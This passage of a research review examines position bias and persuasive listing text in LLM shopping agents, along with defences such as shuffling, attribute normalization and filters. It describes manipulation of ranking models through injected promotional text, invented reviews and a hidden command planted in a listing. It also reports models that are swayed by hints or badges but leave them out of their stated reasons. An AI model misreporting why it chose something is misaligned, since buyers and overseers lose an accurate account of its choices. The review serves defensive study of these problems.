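Part of the explanation may be that the method learns only from the model's top choice in each run, which gives little information about the other 24 items. But the top of the list wasn't stable either. Another paper, *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), reports that between runs with the same model and similar film lists, the top five agreed by 67% for a single pass and 22% with calibration. Two random sets of five out of 25 would overlap by 20% on average.

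The calibration results also show a weakness in a common test for position effects, which compares how often items from each place are chosen. On average, the method gave items from every place a similar chance of reaching the top five. The agent that always picks the kettle after Kettle A also buys equally often from every place, although its choice between B and C depends only on the order. To find this kind of dependence, a tester has to reorder the *same* list and see whether the pick changes.

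Every list of 25 books contained at least one relevant book, so a random ranking would have a hit rate of at least 20%. Llama-3.2-3B reached 21.5% with one pass, 23.0% with three and 23.5% with calibration. A model this close to chance has little real preference for averaging to recover, and some of the gain from calibration may come from replacing a poor ranking with a nearly random one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that averaging makes rankings more stable than that it makes them more accurate.

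### The same test with a larger model

Bito, Ren and He (2025) earlier tested Llama 3.3 70B in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They gave it lists of up to 30 films or books to rank and checked how many of a user's three favorites appeared in its top five. It did much better than a random ranking, which for a list of 30 would put 17% of the favorites in the top five on average.

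| Lists of 30 | Favorites found, films | Favorites found, books | Pairs that two runs rank differently, films | Pairs that two runs rank differently, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 43% | 53% | 25% | 26% |
| Three shuffled passes | 45% | 52% | 16% | 19% |
| Repeated selection | 50% | 44% | 11% | 15% |

Even at this size, two runs over the same 30 films disagreed on a quarter of the pairs. Averaging again made the rankings more stable and hardly changed their accuracy. Repeated selection was the most stable, but it found more of the user's favorite films and fewer of their favorite books, so its extra passes did not reliably improve the recommendations.

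Averaging did less well on a second check, which compared the ranking of a list with the ranking of the same list reversed. It scored about the same as a single pass. This is odd, because reversing a list shouldn't affect a method that then shuffles it. The most likely explanation is that the researchers ran this check on the individual passes before combining them.

These experiments may also understate how much averaging can help a shopper. The researchers shuffled the lists at random, so lucky orders offset unlucky ones in the single-pass score. Averaging also protects shoppers when a store always lists its most profitable product first, which leaves no lucky orders to offset the unlucky one. In the two-product example, the single-pass agent picks the better product 18.2% of the time in such a store.

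### Changing how the model reads the list

Product order affects a language model's choice partly because the model processes the list as one long text. In a list of kettles, it processes the third after the first two, so the earlier descriptions can influence how it represents the third. The third description is also further from the user's request.

InvariRank, a ranking system by Bito and colleagues, removes both differences. It prevents the model from using one item's text while processing another, and it numbers the words of every item as if that item came directly after the user's history. Each item's score therefore depends only on the history and the item's own text. The system computes all the scores in a single pass, and in principle they are the same for any order.

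InvariRank requires extra training, so the fair comparison is with the same model after the same training but with normal reading. Both columns for each measure below come from lists of 25:

| | Hit rate, normal reading | Hit rate, InvariRank | Pairs ranked differently, normal reading | Pairs ranked differently, InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, films | 98.8% | 97.0% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3B, books | 48.1% | 47.2% | 11.2% | 0.8% |
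| Mistral-7B, films | 99.4% | 97.7% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B, books | 56.3% | 52.2% | 13.0% | 0.8% |

The order of the list almost stopped mattering, but the hit rate fell by 1 to 4 percentage points. The few remaining differences may come from rounding when two items have nearly equal scores. Training on the task had a larger effect on accuracy than either way of reading. Without this training, Llama-3B had a hit rate of 48% on the film lists and 14% on the book lists.

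The researchers also tested the two changes separately. Stopping items from influencing each other reduced the share of pairs ranked differently to 4%, while the new numbering alone left it at 23%. Most of the order effect therefore came from the model using some items to interpret others, which is also how it compares them.

### Scoring each product in its own call

Someone who uses a commercial model can't change how it processes text, but can give it one product at a time. The software sends each kettle with the user's request in a separate call, asks for a score, and sorts the results. Because each call contains only one kettle, product order can't influence the scores.

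Du and Liu compared this with side-by-side reading in the same models. Each list had 15 candidates and one correct match, so chance is 6.7%. The figures show how often the model ranked the correct match first:

| | Each candidate alone | All candidates side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés for a job, ChatGLM3 (6 billion parameters) | 32.7% | 7.9% |
| Jobs for a person, InternLM2.5 (20 billion) | 53.9% | 46.2% |
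| Résumés for a job, GLM-4 (over 100 billion) | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| Jobs for a person, GLM-4 (over 100 billion) | 36.3% | 59.9% |

The smaller models did better with one candidate at a time, and ChatGLM3 was barely above chance with the whole list. The large model, GLM-4, did better when it could compare the candidates, especially for jobs. Current shopping agents run on large models, so they could do substantially worse if they score products separately. But position still affected GLM-4, which did best when the right résumé was near the beginning or end of the list and worse when it was in the middle.

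Separate scoring repeats the user's request in every call, but it can still use fewer tokens than averaging over shuffled orders. In Du and Liu's data, an average job posting has 352 tokens and an average résumé has 1,214. Reading one posting and 15 résumés together takes 18,562 tokens, not counting the instructions. Reading the posting again with each résumé takes 23,490, or 27% more, while three shuffled passes take 55,686. The separate calls can also run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait 15 times as long.

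A model can use this budget to reason about each item. *Reasoning to Rank* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write an assessment of one product at a time and then score it. On Amazon data, with 20 candidates and one correct answer, it ranked the right musical instrument first in 28% of cases, the right film or show in 34% and the right video game in 33%. DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times as large, read the whole list and ranked the right item first in 18% to 20% of cases. Only the small model was trained for the task, so this comparison doesn't show that separate scoring is better.

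Other lists in the prompt can still cause order effects. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the user's past purchases, the small model's average accuracy hardly changed, but its results varied much more than those of two conventional recommenders.

### What comparison adds

A model shown only Kettle C can't determine that $35 is the lowest price on offer. This doesn't matter if the user wants any kettle under $45 with at least 4.3 stars, because the model can check each kettle separately. But it can't find "the quietest one that isn't much more expensive than the rest" without the other kettles' prices. Separate scores can also be too coarse. If the model gives both B and C eight out of ten, the agent needs another way to choose between them.

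Software can restore part of the comparison by adding facts such as "cheapest of the three" or "$2 more than the cheapest" to each listing before the model scores it. These facts don't depend on the order of the listings. The software can add only facts it can calculate, so this helps more with prices and ratings than with differences in the product descriptions.

Du and Liu modified a 6-billion-parameter model to read each résumé mostly in isolation, while letting ten tokens per résumé exchange information with the others. After training, it ranked the right résumé first 79.5% of the time, and the order of the list hardly affected its results. The same model reached 70.5% both when trained to score résumés alone and when trained on whole lists without this restriction. This suggests that a model can escape the position effect while still making some comparison between candidates, although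 the design again requires access to the model's internals.

They also tried using the position effect. A simple text-matching program moved the most promising résumés to the front of the list, where GLM-4 was more likely to choose them. The right résumé came first in 70.0% of cases, up from 68.2%, with no extra model calls. In a shop, though, this gives whoever writes the sorting program the same influence that the store had before. A developer who sorts by price, for instance, would make the agent favor cheap products for their position as well as their price.

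### How far the results apply to shopping agents

Most of this evidence comes from small models ranking books, films, résumés and similar items. Many of these models are older than the ones in current shopping agents. The lists of films and books also lack most of what makes products hard to compare, such as prices and specifications the user must trade off.

Studies of shopping agents have used shuffled orders mainly for measurement, as Allouah and colleagues did in ACES. Buecheler and colleagues balanced the order of two products so that position wouldn't distort their estimates of other cues. Neither study tested whether an agent that combines its picks over several orders buys better products. This would be hard to test with the existing ACES data, because prices and labels changed along with the order in each scenario.

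A direct test would keep eight listings fixed and let the store choose their order, including the order that favors its worst product. It would use the same model to compare a single call, a vote over the eight lists of a Williams design, and scoring each product separately. Each simulated buyer would need a known best product. The test would count how often the pick changes with the store's order and record tokens and waiting time.

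Averaging is also easier to add to some agents than to others. If the agent reads a data feed, the software only has to rearrange the entries, but if it reads screenshots of a web page, the software has to rebuild the page and take a new screenshot for each order. If the agent opens listings one by one, shuffling the final comparison doesn't help the listings it never opened.

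## Rewriting listings as plain attributes

Shuffling gives every product a turn in the good positions, but it leaves persuasive wording in the listings. Normalization replaces each listing with a record of plain attributes, which removes that wording but can keep any facts in it. The agent avoids reading the sellers' text only if it receives the records alone, because it would have to read the listings to build its own comparison table.

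### From a listing to a record

The developer first chooses the fields, which depend on the kind of product. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a model that reorders shopping results, uses 16 fields, including material, fit, neckline, sleeve and price. Most of these would be empty for a kettle, which needs fields such as capacity and time to boil. A model can also propose the fields. *Breaking the Autoregressive Chain* (2026), a paper on faster attribute extraction, prompts a model for up to 16 per product category.

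A model then reads each listing and fills in the fields. The prompt needs to allow empty fields, because otherwise the model may guess a value from what similar products usually have. The prompt in *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), a study of attribute extraction, instructs the model to extract a product's brand, color, size and material, and to write "null" for anything missing.

*Can Complementary Signals Bridge Similarity Islands?* (2026), a paper on product recommendation, uses a stricter prompt. The model must support every fact with a word-for-word quotation of at most 12 words from the listing, and leave a field empty if it has none. Ordinary software can then delete any value whose quotation isn't in the listing. This catches facts that the model invented, but not the seller's false claims, because those are in the listing.

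Code can also convert the units, which is safer than leaving the arithmetic to a model. Finally, the software discards anything without a field, including promotional wording, badges and sponsorship labels.

Sometimes the store's catalogue already contains the attribute values. The system in *From Unstructured to Structured* (2026) takes what it can from the catalogue and uses a language model only for attributes the catalogue lacks. A large online retailer has put a first version of the system into production.

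### The kettles as records

Suppose the seller of Kettle A adds the sentence "Our best-selling kettle boils a full 57 fl oz in just 7 minutes, for stress-free mornings." Code converts 57 fluid ounces to 1.7 litres, and the 7 minutes go into a field for the time to boil. "Just" and "for stress-free mornings" have no field, so they are left out. "Best-selling" is harder to classify. It may be true, and the store could check it, but the listing gives no sales figure to record. Kettle C's sentence, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", becomes a return rate of 10%.

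| | Price | Rating | Capacity | Time to boil | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | $40 | 4.3 out of 5 | 1.7 L | 7 min | not stated |
| Kettle B | $37 | 4.5 out of 5 | 1.7 L | not stated | not stated |
| Kettle C | $35 | 4.5 out of 5 | 1.7 L | not stated | 10% |

The agent now has to decide how to treat an empty field. This buyer would pay $50 to avoid a return. If the agent treats an unknown return rate as zero, the expected costs are $40 for A, $37 for B and $40 for C, so it buys B. If it assumes buyers return all three kettles equally often, the expected costs are $45, $42 and $40, so it buys C.

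The rule for missing values therefore determines which kettle the agent buys, though a developer might write it without realizing this. Treating unknown rates as zero happens to lead to the best kettle here, but filling the gaps from the store's return records would be safer.

### What one sentence is worth

How much normalization can help depends on how strongly the sellers' sentences affect the agent. Buecheler and colleagues measured this effect by finding the price-equivalents of individual sentences. Their audit shows how much influence there is to remove, but it did not test normalization.

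The researchers created six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The two products in a pair have the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and their neutral descriptions are about equally long. The researchers added a sentence to one description and asked a model which product it would recommend. They then repeated the question with the product that had the added sentence priced 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26% above the other.

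Each pair got 24 trials at each premium. Each product carried the sentence in half of them, and the product with the sentence appeared first as often as second. Testing one sentence on one model normally took 1,152 trials (6 pairs × 8 premiums × 24), and the main audit of seven models took 113,472.

The price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses the product with the sentence in 50% of trials. The researchers estimated it by drawing a straight line between the results on either side of 50%. For example, if the model chooses that product in 70% of trials at a 12% premium and in 40% at an 18% premium, the price-equivalent is 16%.

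Testing only at equal prices would have hidden most of the differences between the cues. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose headphones with a sentence about a printed serial number 99% of the time, and headphones with a claim of 10,000 customers 100% of the time. But a 2% price premium cancelled the effect of the serial number sentence, while it took a 12.9% premium to cancel the effect of the customer claim.

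| Sentence on one of two matched headphones | Price-equivalent for GPT-4o | What normalization would do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong social proof: best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | Drop "best-selling", but perhaps record the number of customers |
| Authority: recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | Drop it, unless the record has a field for endorsements |
| Gain against loss: 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, against 1 out of 10 returns it | 22.3% | Give both products a return rate of 10% |
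| Scarcity: only a few left in stock | 1.6% | Drop it, or record the stock level |
| Neutral: a printed serial number on the housing | 2.0% | Drop it |
| The same number in another format: 25% against 1 in 4, or 4.8 out of 5 against 9.6 out of 10 | 0% | Convert both to one format |

For a $130 pair of headphones, the premium for gain framing is $29. The premiums for coffee machines were similar, at 15.0% for strong social proof, 21.6% for a recommendation by coffee experts, and more than 26% for gain framing.

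These percentages are approximate. For strong social proof, results for individual pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to more than 26%, and rephrasing the question to the model changed the figures for strong cues by up to about 8 points.

### What could survive in a field

Gain framing is the clearest case for normalization. Both products have the same return rate, so removing the framing would make their records identical. GPT-4o had no problem with number formats in this test, so converting them would not have helped.

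An expert recommendation could survive the rewriting. The rule that every fact needs a quotation doesn't exclude it, because the listing contains the words. If the record has a field for endorsements, the agent will still read that audio experts recommend the product. GPT-4o seems to respond to the meaning of such a claim, since a recommendation by audio experts had an effect of only 1.9% when the product was a coffee machine. An endorsement from experts in the relevant product might therefore keep much of its effect in a field.

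How much normalization reduces the effect of social proof depends on which part of the sentence persuades the model. "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth only 1.3%. The stronger version adds "best-selling" and raises the number to 10,000, so the audit can't separate the effects of the two changes. If "best-selling" makes the difference, normalization removes most of the effect, but if the number does, a field for customer count could preserve it.

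The serial number gives no reason to prefer one pair of headphones, yet GPT-4o nearly always chose the pair that mentioned it when prices were equal. A filled field beside an empty one in a table might sway a close decision in the same way. In the kettle table, the time to boil could help Kettle A just because the other sellers didn't state theirs.

The benefit would also vary between models:

| Price-equivalent, headphones | Strong social proof | Authority | Gain against loss |
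|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% |

A weak cue can offset a large premium if price has little effect on a model's choices, so these price-equivalents don't rank the models by how easily sellers can influence them. When two identical products differed in price by 10%, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one only 1% of the time, but GPT-4o mini did so 35% of the time.

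### Wording and format still matter

In one test from the audit, Buecheler and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write twelve truthful versions of the same product description, all with the same facts and the same claims about popularity and scarcity. GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across the versions. The test used a single pair of products, and the descriptions still contained cues, so neutral texts may vary less. But a normalizer that writes neutral prose has to choose wording for each product, and that wording could become a new presentation cue.

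Fixed fields largely avoid this, as long as nothing turns them back into prose. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* deliberately turns them into prose to create training data. A language model writes up the fields in five styles that differ in phrasing, order and choice of attributes. Every version keeps the same preference label, so training on this data rewards a model for ignoring the style.

The other warning concerns Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Strong social proof was worth 2.0% on headphones when the product cards were in an ordinary prompt, and 10.8% in an earlier run that passed the same cards as a structured object. For coffee machines, the figures were 1.6% and more than 26%.

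The structured object changed the listing's format but kept the promotional sentence. The ACES data feed likewise kept the "Overall Pick" badge, which had a stronger effect there than on the web page. Putting a listing into fields can make a cue more influential if the cue is also given a field.

### A test with software tools

No published experiment seems to have extracted attributes from real product listings, given them to a shopping agent and checked whether it buys better products. The closest test comparing attribute fields with prose uses software tools instead of products. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools for a task such as sending an email to 120 people.

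One tool could do the job, and the other had too low a limit, such as three recipients. The weaker tool's listing also contained praise with no checkable claims. Wang showed the listings as prose, as fields with the praise alongside, and as fields alone.

| How often the model chose the tool that could do the job | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% | 89% |
| Fields with praise | 75% | 87% |
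| Fields alone | 88% | 100% |

Listing tools as fields without praise clearly led to better choices, raising nano's accuracy from 49% to 88%. Deleting the praise alone would have produced most of that improvement, since nano chose the right tool 84% of the time when the listings were plain prose without praise. For mini, the fields made no difference until Wang removed the praise from them.

Units may explain some of the remaining errors. To handle a 300 MB file, Nano had to choose between a tool with a 5 MB limit and one with a 2 GB limit. It chose wrongly half the time when the listings were prose without praise, and 30% of the time when they contained only fields. When the request and the limits both counted email recipients, it made no mistakes with prose listings without praise. Wang notes that a handful of tasks can't establish the cause, but recommends stating limits in the units that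 users' tasks involve.

Listing order also continued to matter. With prose listings that included praise, nano chose the right tool 71 percentage points more often when it was listed second than when it was listed first. With fields alone, the gap was 20 points, which is still large enough to justify shuffling the records.

Applying these results to shopping takes some caution. The models were small, each choice had only two options, and Wang did part of the analysis after seeing the data. The researcher also wrote the fields, so they were correct. A shopping agent would have to get them from an extractor or from the sellers.

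### Neutral paraphrase and filters

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting real Amazon listings as neutral prose instead of fields. They had GPT-4o mini rank ten products for each search, and tried to raise one listing's rank by adding either a step-by-step argument for the product or invented reviews. In one case, added text that criticized rival products by name moved a car engine hose from tenth place to first.

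The researchers compared three defenses on 240 attacks. The first had a language model paraphrase every listing neutrally, and the second cut every description to 500 characters. The third was their own system, in which a model looks for persuasive techniques and software moves suspicious listings to the bottom.

| | Attacked product in the top three | Honest products pushed out of the top three | Extra model calls per ranking |
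|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48.7% | – | 0 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 7.9% | 4.0% | 10 |
| Cutting to 500 characters | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Detecting and demoting | 0.4% | 0.6% | 10 |

Across a larger set of Amazon searches, the same kind of target product reached the top three about 7% of the time without any attack. Paraphrasing therefore returned the attacked products to roughly their normal level, as a neutralizing method should. Demotion pushed them below that level, so it removed the text's influence but also penalized the seller.

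Cutting the descriptions worked this well at least partly because the attacks came at the end of long listings. A seller who knew about the limit could put the promotion first, so the result probably wouldn't last.

Yu and colleagues count the displaced honest products as damage. They also tested rewrites that only changed a listing's style, such as by making it more fluent or easier to understand. Of 44 such listings that reached the top three, paraphrasing pushed 30 back out. Those sellers lose out, but normalization should affect products that owe their rank to fluent writing. The study didn't independently measure which products suited the buyer best, so we can't tell from it whether buyers were better or worse off.

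Paraphrasing was less effective against rewrites that added things like extra keywords or invented quotations, sources or statistics to a listing. It stopped 35 of the 51 that had succeeded. A neutral paraphrase may well repeat an invented statistic, since the paraphrasing model can't distinguish invented statistics from real ones.

A filter that only looks for promotional language misses more. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of editing a description to raise its rank, using 729 target items. The strongest simple rewrites gained about one place in a list of ten on average. The researchers then tested two filters, one using a list of promotional words and phrases and the other using a language model's judgment. Whenever a filter flagged an edited description, they restored the original. With the language model's threshold set to flag 6% of unedited descriptions,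 several strong rewrites kept most of their gain, as did texts that an attacking model had refined by repeatedly querying the ranker.

Restoring the original also assumes that someone has it. A shopping agent normally sees only the seller's latest version.

### Fewer tokens, after the first few comparisons

Records are shorter than listings. In *From Unstructured to Structured*, a product takes about 300 tokens as attributes and 700 as raw text, a reduction of 57%. But if the extractor reads 700 tokens and writes 300, it uses 1,000 per product. Each later comparison saves 400, so by the third comparison the total saved exceeds the tokens used for extraction. This estimate leaves out the extractor's instructions and the usually higher price of output tokens.

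Comparing eight products once would take 5,600 tokens with the raw listings and 10,400 with extraction. But if the agent compares them in eight shuffled orders, extraction reduces the total from 44,800 tokens to 27,200. A store that reuses the extracted records for many customers saves even more, although it has to update them when the listings change.

### Errors in extraction

Even a good extractor will make mistakes somewhere in a long list. If it gets each value right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a table of eight products with five fields each will contain at least one error 55% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

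Some of these errors matter much more than others. *Breaking the Autoregressive Chain* separates missing values from incorrect ones when it scores an extractor. A missing value lowers recall, the share of available information that the extractor gets right. An incorrect value also lowers precision, the share of the extractor's answers that are right. Neither score measures how an error affects a purchase. This buyer loses nothing if the extractor misses Kettle A's time to boil, but if it turns "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" into a return rate of 90%, Kettle C's expected cost rises from $40 to $80 and the agent won't consider it.

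Published accuracy figures can also be hard to compare. *Beyond Exact Match* found that the scoring method matters more than the choice of model. For example, a strict test might count "navy" as wrong when the reference answer is "dark blue", while a more lenient one would accept it.

Using the store's own fields doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Auto prompting without training labels* (2025), a paper on checking product catalogues, reports that structured fields often disagree with the sellers' descriptions. If the catalogue lists Kettle B's capacity as 1.5 litres and the description lists it as 1.7, the record should show both figures. Keeping only one would hide an uncertainty that the buyer might want to resolve before paying.

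### What the fields leave out

Some useful information doesn't fit into a field. A kettle's description might mention that the handle gets hot when the kettle is full, or that the lid is hard to open with one hand. A normalizer without a suitable field deletes this along with the advertising. The developer could add a field for other remarks, but that would let the sellers' wording back in.

Fields that require judgment have a similar weakness. The clothing fields in *ZooWork-ShopRanker* include style and occasion, which can't be measured the way sleeve length can. A seller who calls a plain shirt "effortlessly elegant" may get it recorded as suitable for formal occasions. The extractor reads the same persuasive text the shopping agent would have read, so some of the persuasion can reach the agent as an apparently neutral value.

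The extractor is safer than the shopping agent in one respect, because it doesn't choose a product. If it processes each listing separately, a command to "select this kettle" has no choice to influence. But a listing could contain a hidden command to record a return rate of 0%. Requiring the extractor to quote the listing as evidence wouldn't help, because the seller can put that figure in the listing.

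Sellers would have a strong incentive to put false values in the fields. Wang calculates that, when two tools compete, a provider gains by adding praise unless doing so costs more than 82 to 92% of its fair share of traffic, depending on the model. If the agent never sees praise, nobody gains from writing it, and false values become the obvious alternative. Wang says that tool directories would need to verify their fields, but did not test a way to do so.

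### Who chooses the fields

Whoever chooses the fields decides what the agent can consider. The kettle store's records favor Kettle C if they leave out return rates and Kettle B if they include accurate ones, even though both versions can be truthful.

*AutoPKG* (2026), a system that organizes product attributes for online stores, prompts a model to focus on a product's inherent characteristics and leave out logistics and packaging. This is a sensible way to describe a product, but it would remove the delivery date, which matters to a customer who needs a kettle by Friday. It might also remove return rates, since they describe what buyers did with the kettle rather than the kettle itself.

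A field can also help a product just because its competitors have nothing to put there. When Wang added a checkable specification to one of two otherwise equivalent tools, such as the 9 km resolution of a weather forecast, nano chose that tool 28 percentage points more often and mini 40 points more often. The descriptions were in prose, but a field that only one seller can fill might have a similar effect. The seller of Kettle A would therefore benefit from a field for the time to boil, even if seven minutes is ordinary.

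To limit this influence, the developer can choose the fields based on the buyer's request before looking at the listings, and show the buyer which ones the agent used. The kettle buyer asked for something reliable, so the record should include the return rate even if the store doesn't publish it. The agent can then look for the figure elsewhere or tell the buyer that it compared the kettles without it.

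## Whether stated reasons become more trustworthy

A table of plain attributes lets a buyer check that Kettle C costs $35, but not whether the agent chose C because of that price. Knowing how agents explain their picks when the cues are still there helps in judging whether the four methods make those explanations more trustworthy.

### What agents mention when cues are present

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that intercepts an online store's pages and edits them before an agent reads them. In every trial, the agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must add the better product to the cart. It reads the page's code, without pictures, and writes down its thoughts and notes before each action.

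The researchers chose 50 pairs of products and ten sentences to add below a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" They tested each sentence with each pair, adding it to the first product, the second, or neither, for 1,500 trials per model. They then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with pairs that had equal ratings and prices. Most of the sentences are presentation cues, although "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" also amounts to a lower price.

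The study covered 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being picked. The last column uses pairs with equal ratings and prices, and the other columns use the original pairs.

| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Added sentence | Added sentence, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
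| GPT-4.1 | 7.7 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 30 human participants | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product it had viewed first. The larger models relied mainly on ratings and prices, and the added sentence mattered most when those were equal.

In an appendix, Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' thoughts and notes. GPT-4o recorded whether they mentioned the price, the rating, the added sentence or something else, and which of these decided the choice. Attributes that influenced the choices more in the experiment also tended to come up more in the reasoning. The researchers treat this as preliminary, because the reasoning may not reflect how the agents actually chose and GPT-4o may have misread it.

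The setup limits what we can infer from a mention. The task instructs the agent to record all the information it might need, so a price in its notes shows only that it read the price. In the paper's sample trace, the agent's notes list the price, the rating and "This product cannot be returned", one of the sentences the researchers added. The judge also had no category for viewing order, so it couldn't record whether GPT-4.1 Nano mentioned that factor, which decided nearly all of its picks.

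### From average influence to a single pick

Even a perfect match between how often an agent cites each factor and that factor's average effect would be weak evidence that the stated reason for any one purchase is correct. Suppose an agent makes 100 picks, 40 because of a badge and 60 because of price. It cites the badge 40 times and price 60 times, so the totals match. But if all 40 badge citations are for picks it made because of price, only 20 of the 100 stated reasons are correct.

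Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, found a milder version of this in a task close to product choice. A model read a client's profile with 18 features, such as age and financial goals, recommended one of 13 financial advisors, and named the three features that influenced it most. The researchers then replaced each feature with a very different value and ran the model three more times. A feature's necessity score is the share of those runs in which the model recommended a different advisor.

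The study tested 100 invented clients on eight model settings, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. Across the 18 features, the models generally cited a feature more often when its average necessity score was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.903. Within single answers, the order in which a model listed its three features agreed much less with their scores, at 0.349. In 57.6% of answers, the model left out a feature that scored higher than the lowest-scoring one it cited.

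That last figure is high partly because it compares fifteen uncited features with the weakest of three cited ones, and with only three runs per feature, some will score high by luck. The stated reasons were still informative, since changing the first feature a model cited changed its recommendation 73% of the time. But changing the most influential uncited feature did so 70% of the time, so a client who relied on the stated reason would often miss something about as important.

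### Hints that models use without mentioning

Research on unfaithful explanations has mostly used exam-style questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews these results and extends the test to 12 open models.

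Young asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written hint led the model to switch to that answer. A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, about twice the figure reported earlier. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of a model.

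How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. They acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a professor's opinion, which is closer to "recommended by audio experts", only 53.9% of the time. Young also tried moving the wrong answer to first place, but left this out of the comparison, partly because it added no text for the checks to detect. As in ABxLab, the position effect was the hardest to trace in what the models wrote.

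A shopper usually sees only the model's final reply, not its thinking. A rough keyword search found that the 12 models mentioned the hint in their thinking about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in its thinking 93% of the time and never in its answers. Young believes the models suppress the acknowledgement. Some of the gap may exist simply because the prompt asked for an option, not a justification. But the flight-booking models also sometimes wrote about the sponsorship in their reasoning and left it out of the reply.

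Stated reasons can still contain some truth about how an agent chooses, even if they leave out an important factor. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's behavior. Explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

### How shopping studies grade explanations

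Existing tests of shopping agents' explanations mostly check whether the evidence supports the stated reasons. *ShoppingComp* (2025), a benchmark for shopping agents, has agents write reports justifying their recommendations and grades the reports against experts' criteria. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a judge model checks each stated reason against the evidence the agent cites for it. An agent that bought Kettle B because of the kettle's badge could pass such a check by citing the 4.5-star rating, since the rating is real.

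An agent's stated reason for choosing a product can also leave out why it stopped looking. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that shopped for users with stated values, such as frugality. Once an agent found an item it could justify under those values, it ended the search. GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps when the pages had promotional cues and 5.86 when they didn't. "It fits your budget" may accurately explain why the agent accepted the item, but not why it never looked at a cheaper one further down.

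### Hiding a cue and leaving others

If a filter removes every trace of a badge, the badge can't be a hidden reason for the agent's pick. This is the clearest improvement any of the methods offers, and it doesn't depend on the model getting better at identifying its own reasons. The same explanation, citing price and rating, becomes more complete because there is less for it to leave out.

But other influences can remain. *CAVEAT* tested several store practices one at a time on GPT-5.6 Sol at its low setting. The agent made the best purchase every time when no practice was active, but only 75.0% of the time when the store ranked products in its own interest, even without sponsored slots. With sponsorship labels hidden, the agent could still follow that ranking and give price or quality as its reason.

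CAVEAT also shows, in its test of drip pricing, how a faithful reason can be wrong. The search results show the price of a basic version, and the price of the version the user needs appears only on the product page. This lowered the rate of best purchases to 83.3%. If an agent chose such a product and said that it had the lowest price, it might be giving its actual reason, but the user would still pay more than necessary.

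A filter can also help a developer check the agent's stated reasons. If hiding the badges repeatedly changes the agent's pick, an explanation of the original pick that doesn't mention the badges is incomplete.

### A prompt that changes the reason but not the pick

A debiasing prompt can make an agent's choice less biased but its stated reason less faithful. Suppose an agent compares kettles only by price, but counts an "Overall Pick" badge as a $10 discount. Kettle B has the badge and costs $37, so the agent treats its price as $27 and prefers it to Kettle C at $35. It says, "I chose B because it is the store's Overall Pick."

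The developer now tells the agent to disregard badges. This halves the badge's effect to $5, which leaves B at an effective $32, still below C. The agent picks B again but now says, "I chose B for its 4.5-star rating and fair price." Changing one fact at a time shows how well each reason holds up:

| Change to the listings | Pick with the original prompt | Pick when told to disregard badges |
|---|---|---|
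| None | B | B |
| Remove B's badge | C | C |
| Lower B's rating to 4.3 | B | B |
| Raise B's price to $41 | B | C |

Under both prompts, the badge determines whether the agent chooses B or C, but the agent mentions it only under the first. The second explanation is partly right: it mentions the rating, which has no effect on the choice, and the price, which has more effect than it did under the first prompt. The buyer still gets the best kettle, so someone who checked only the purchases would have no reason to suspect a problem.

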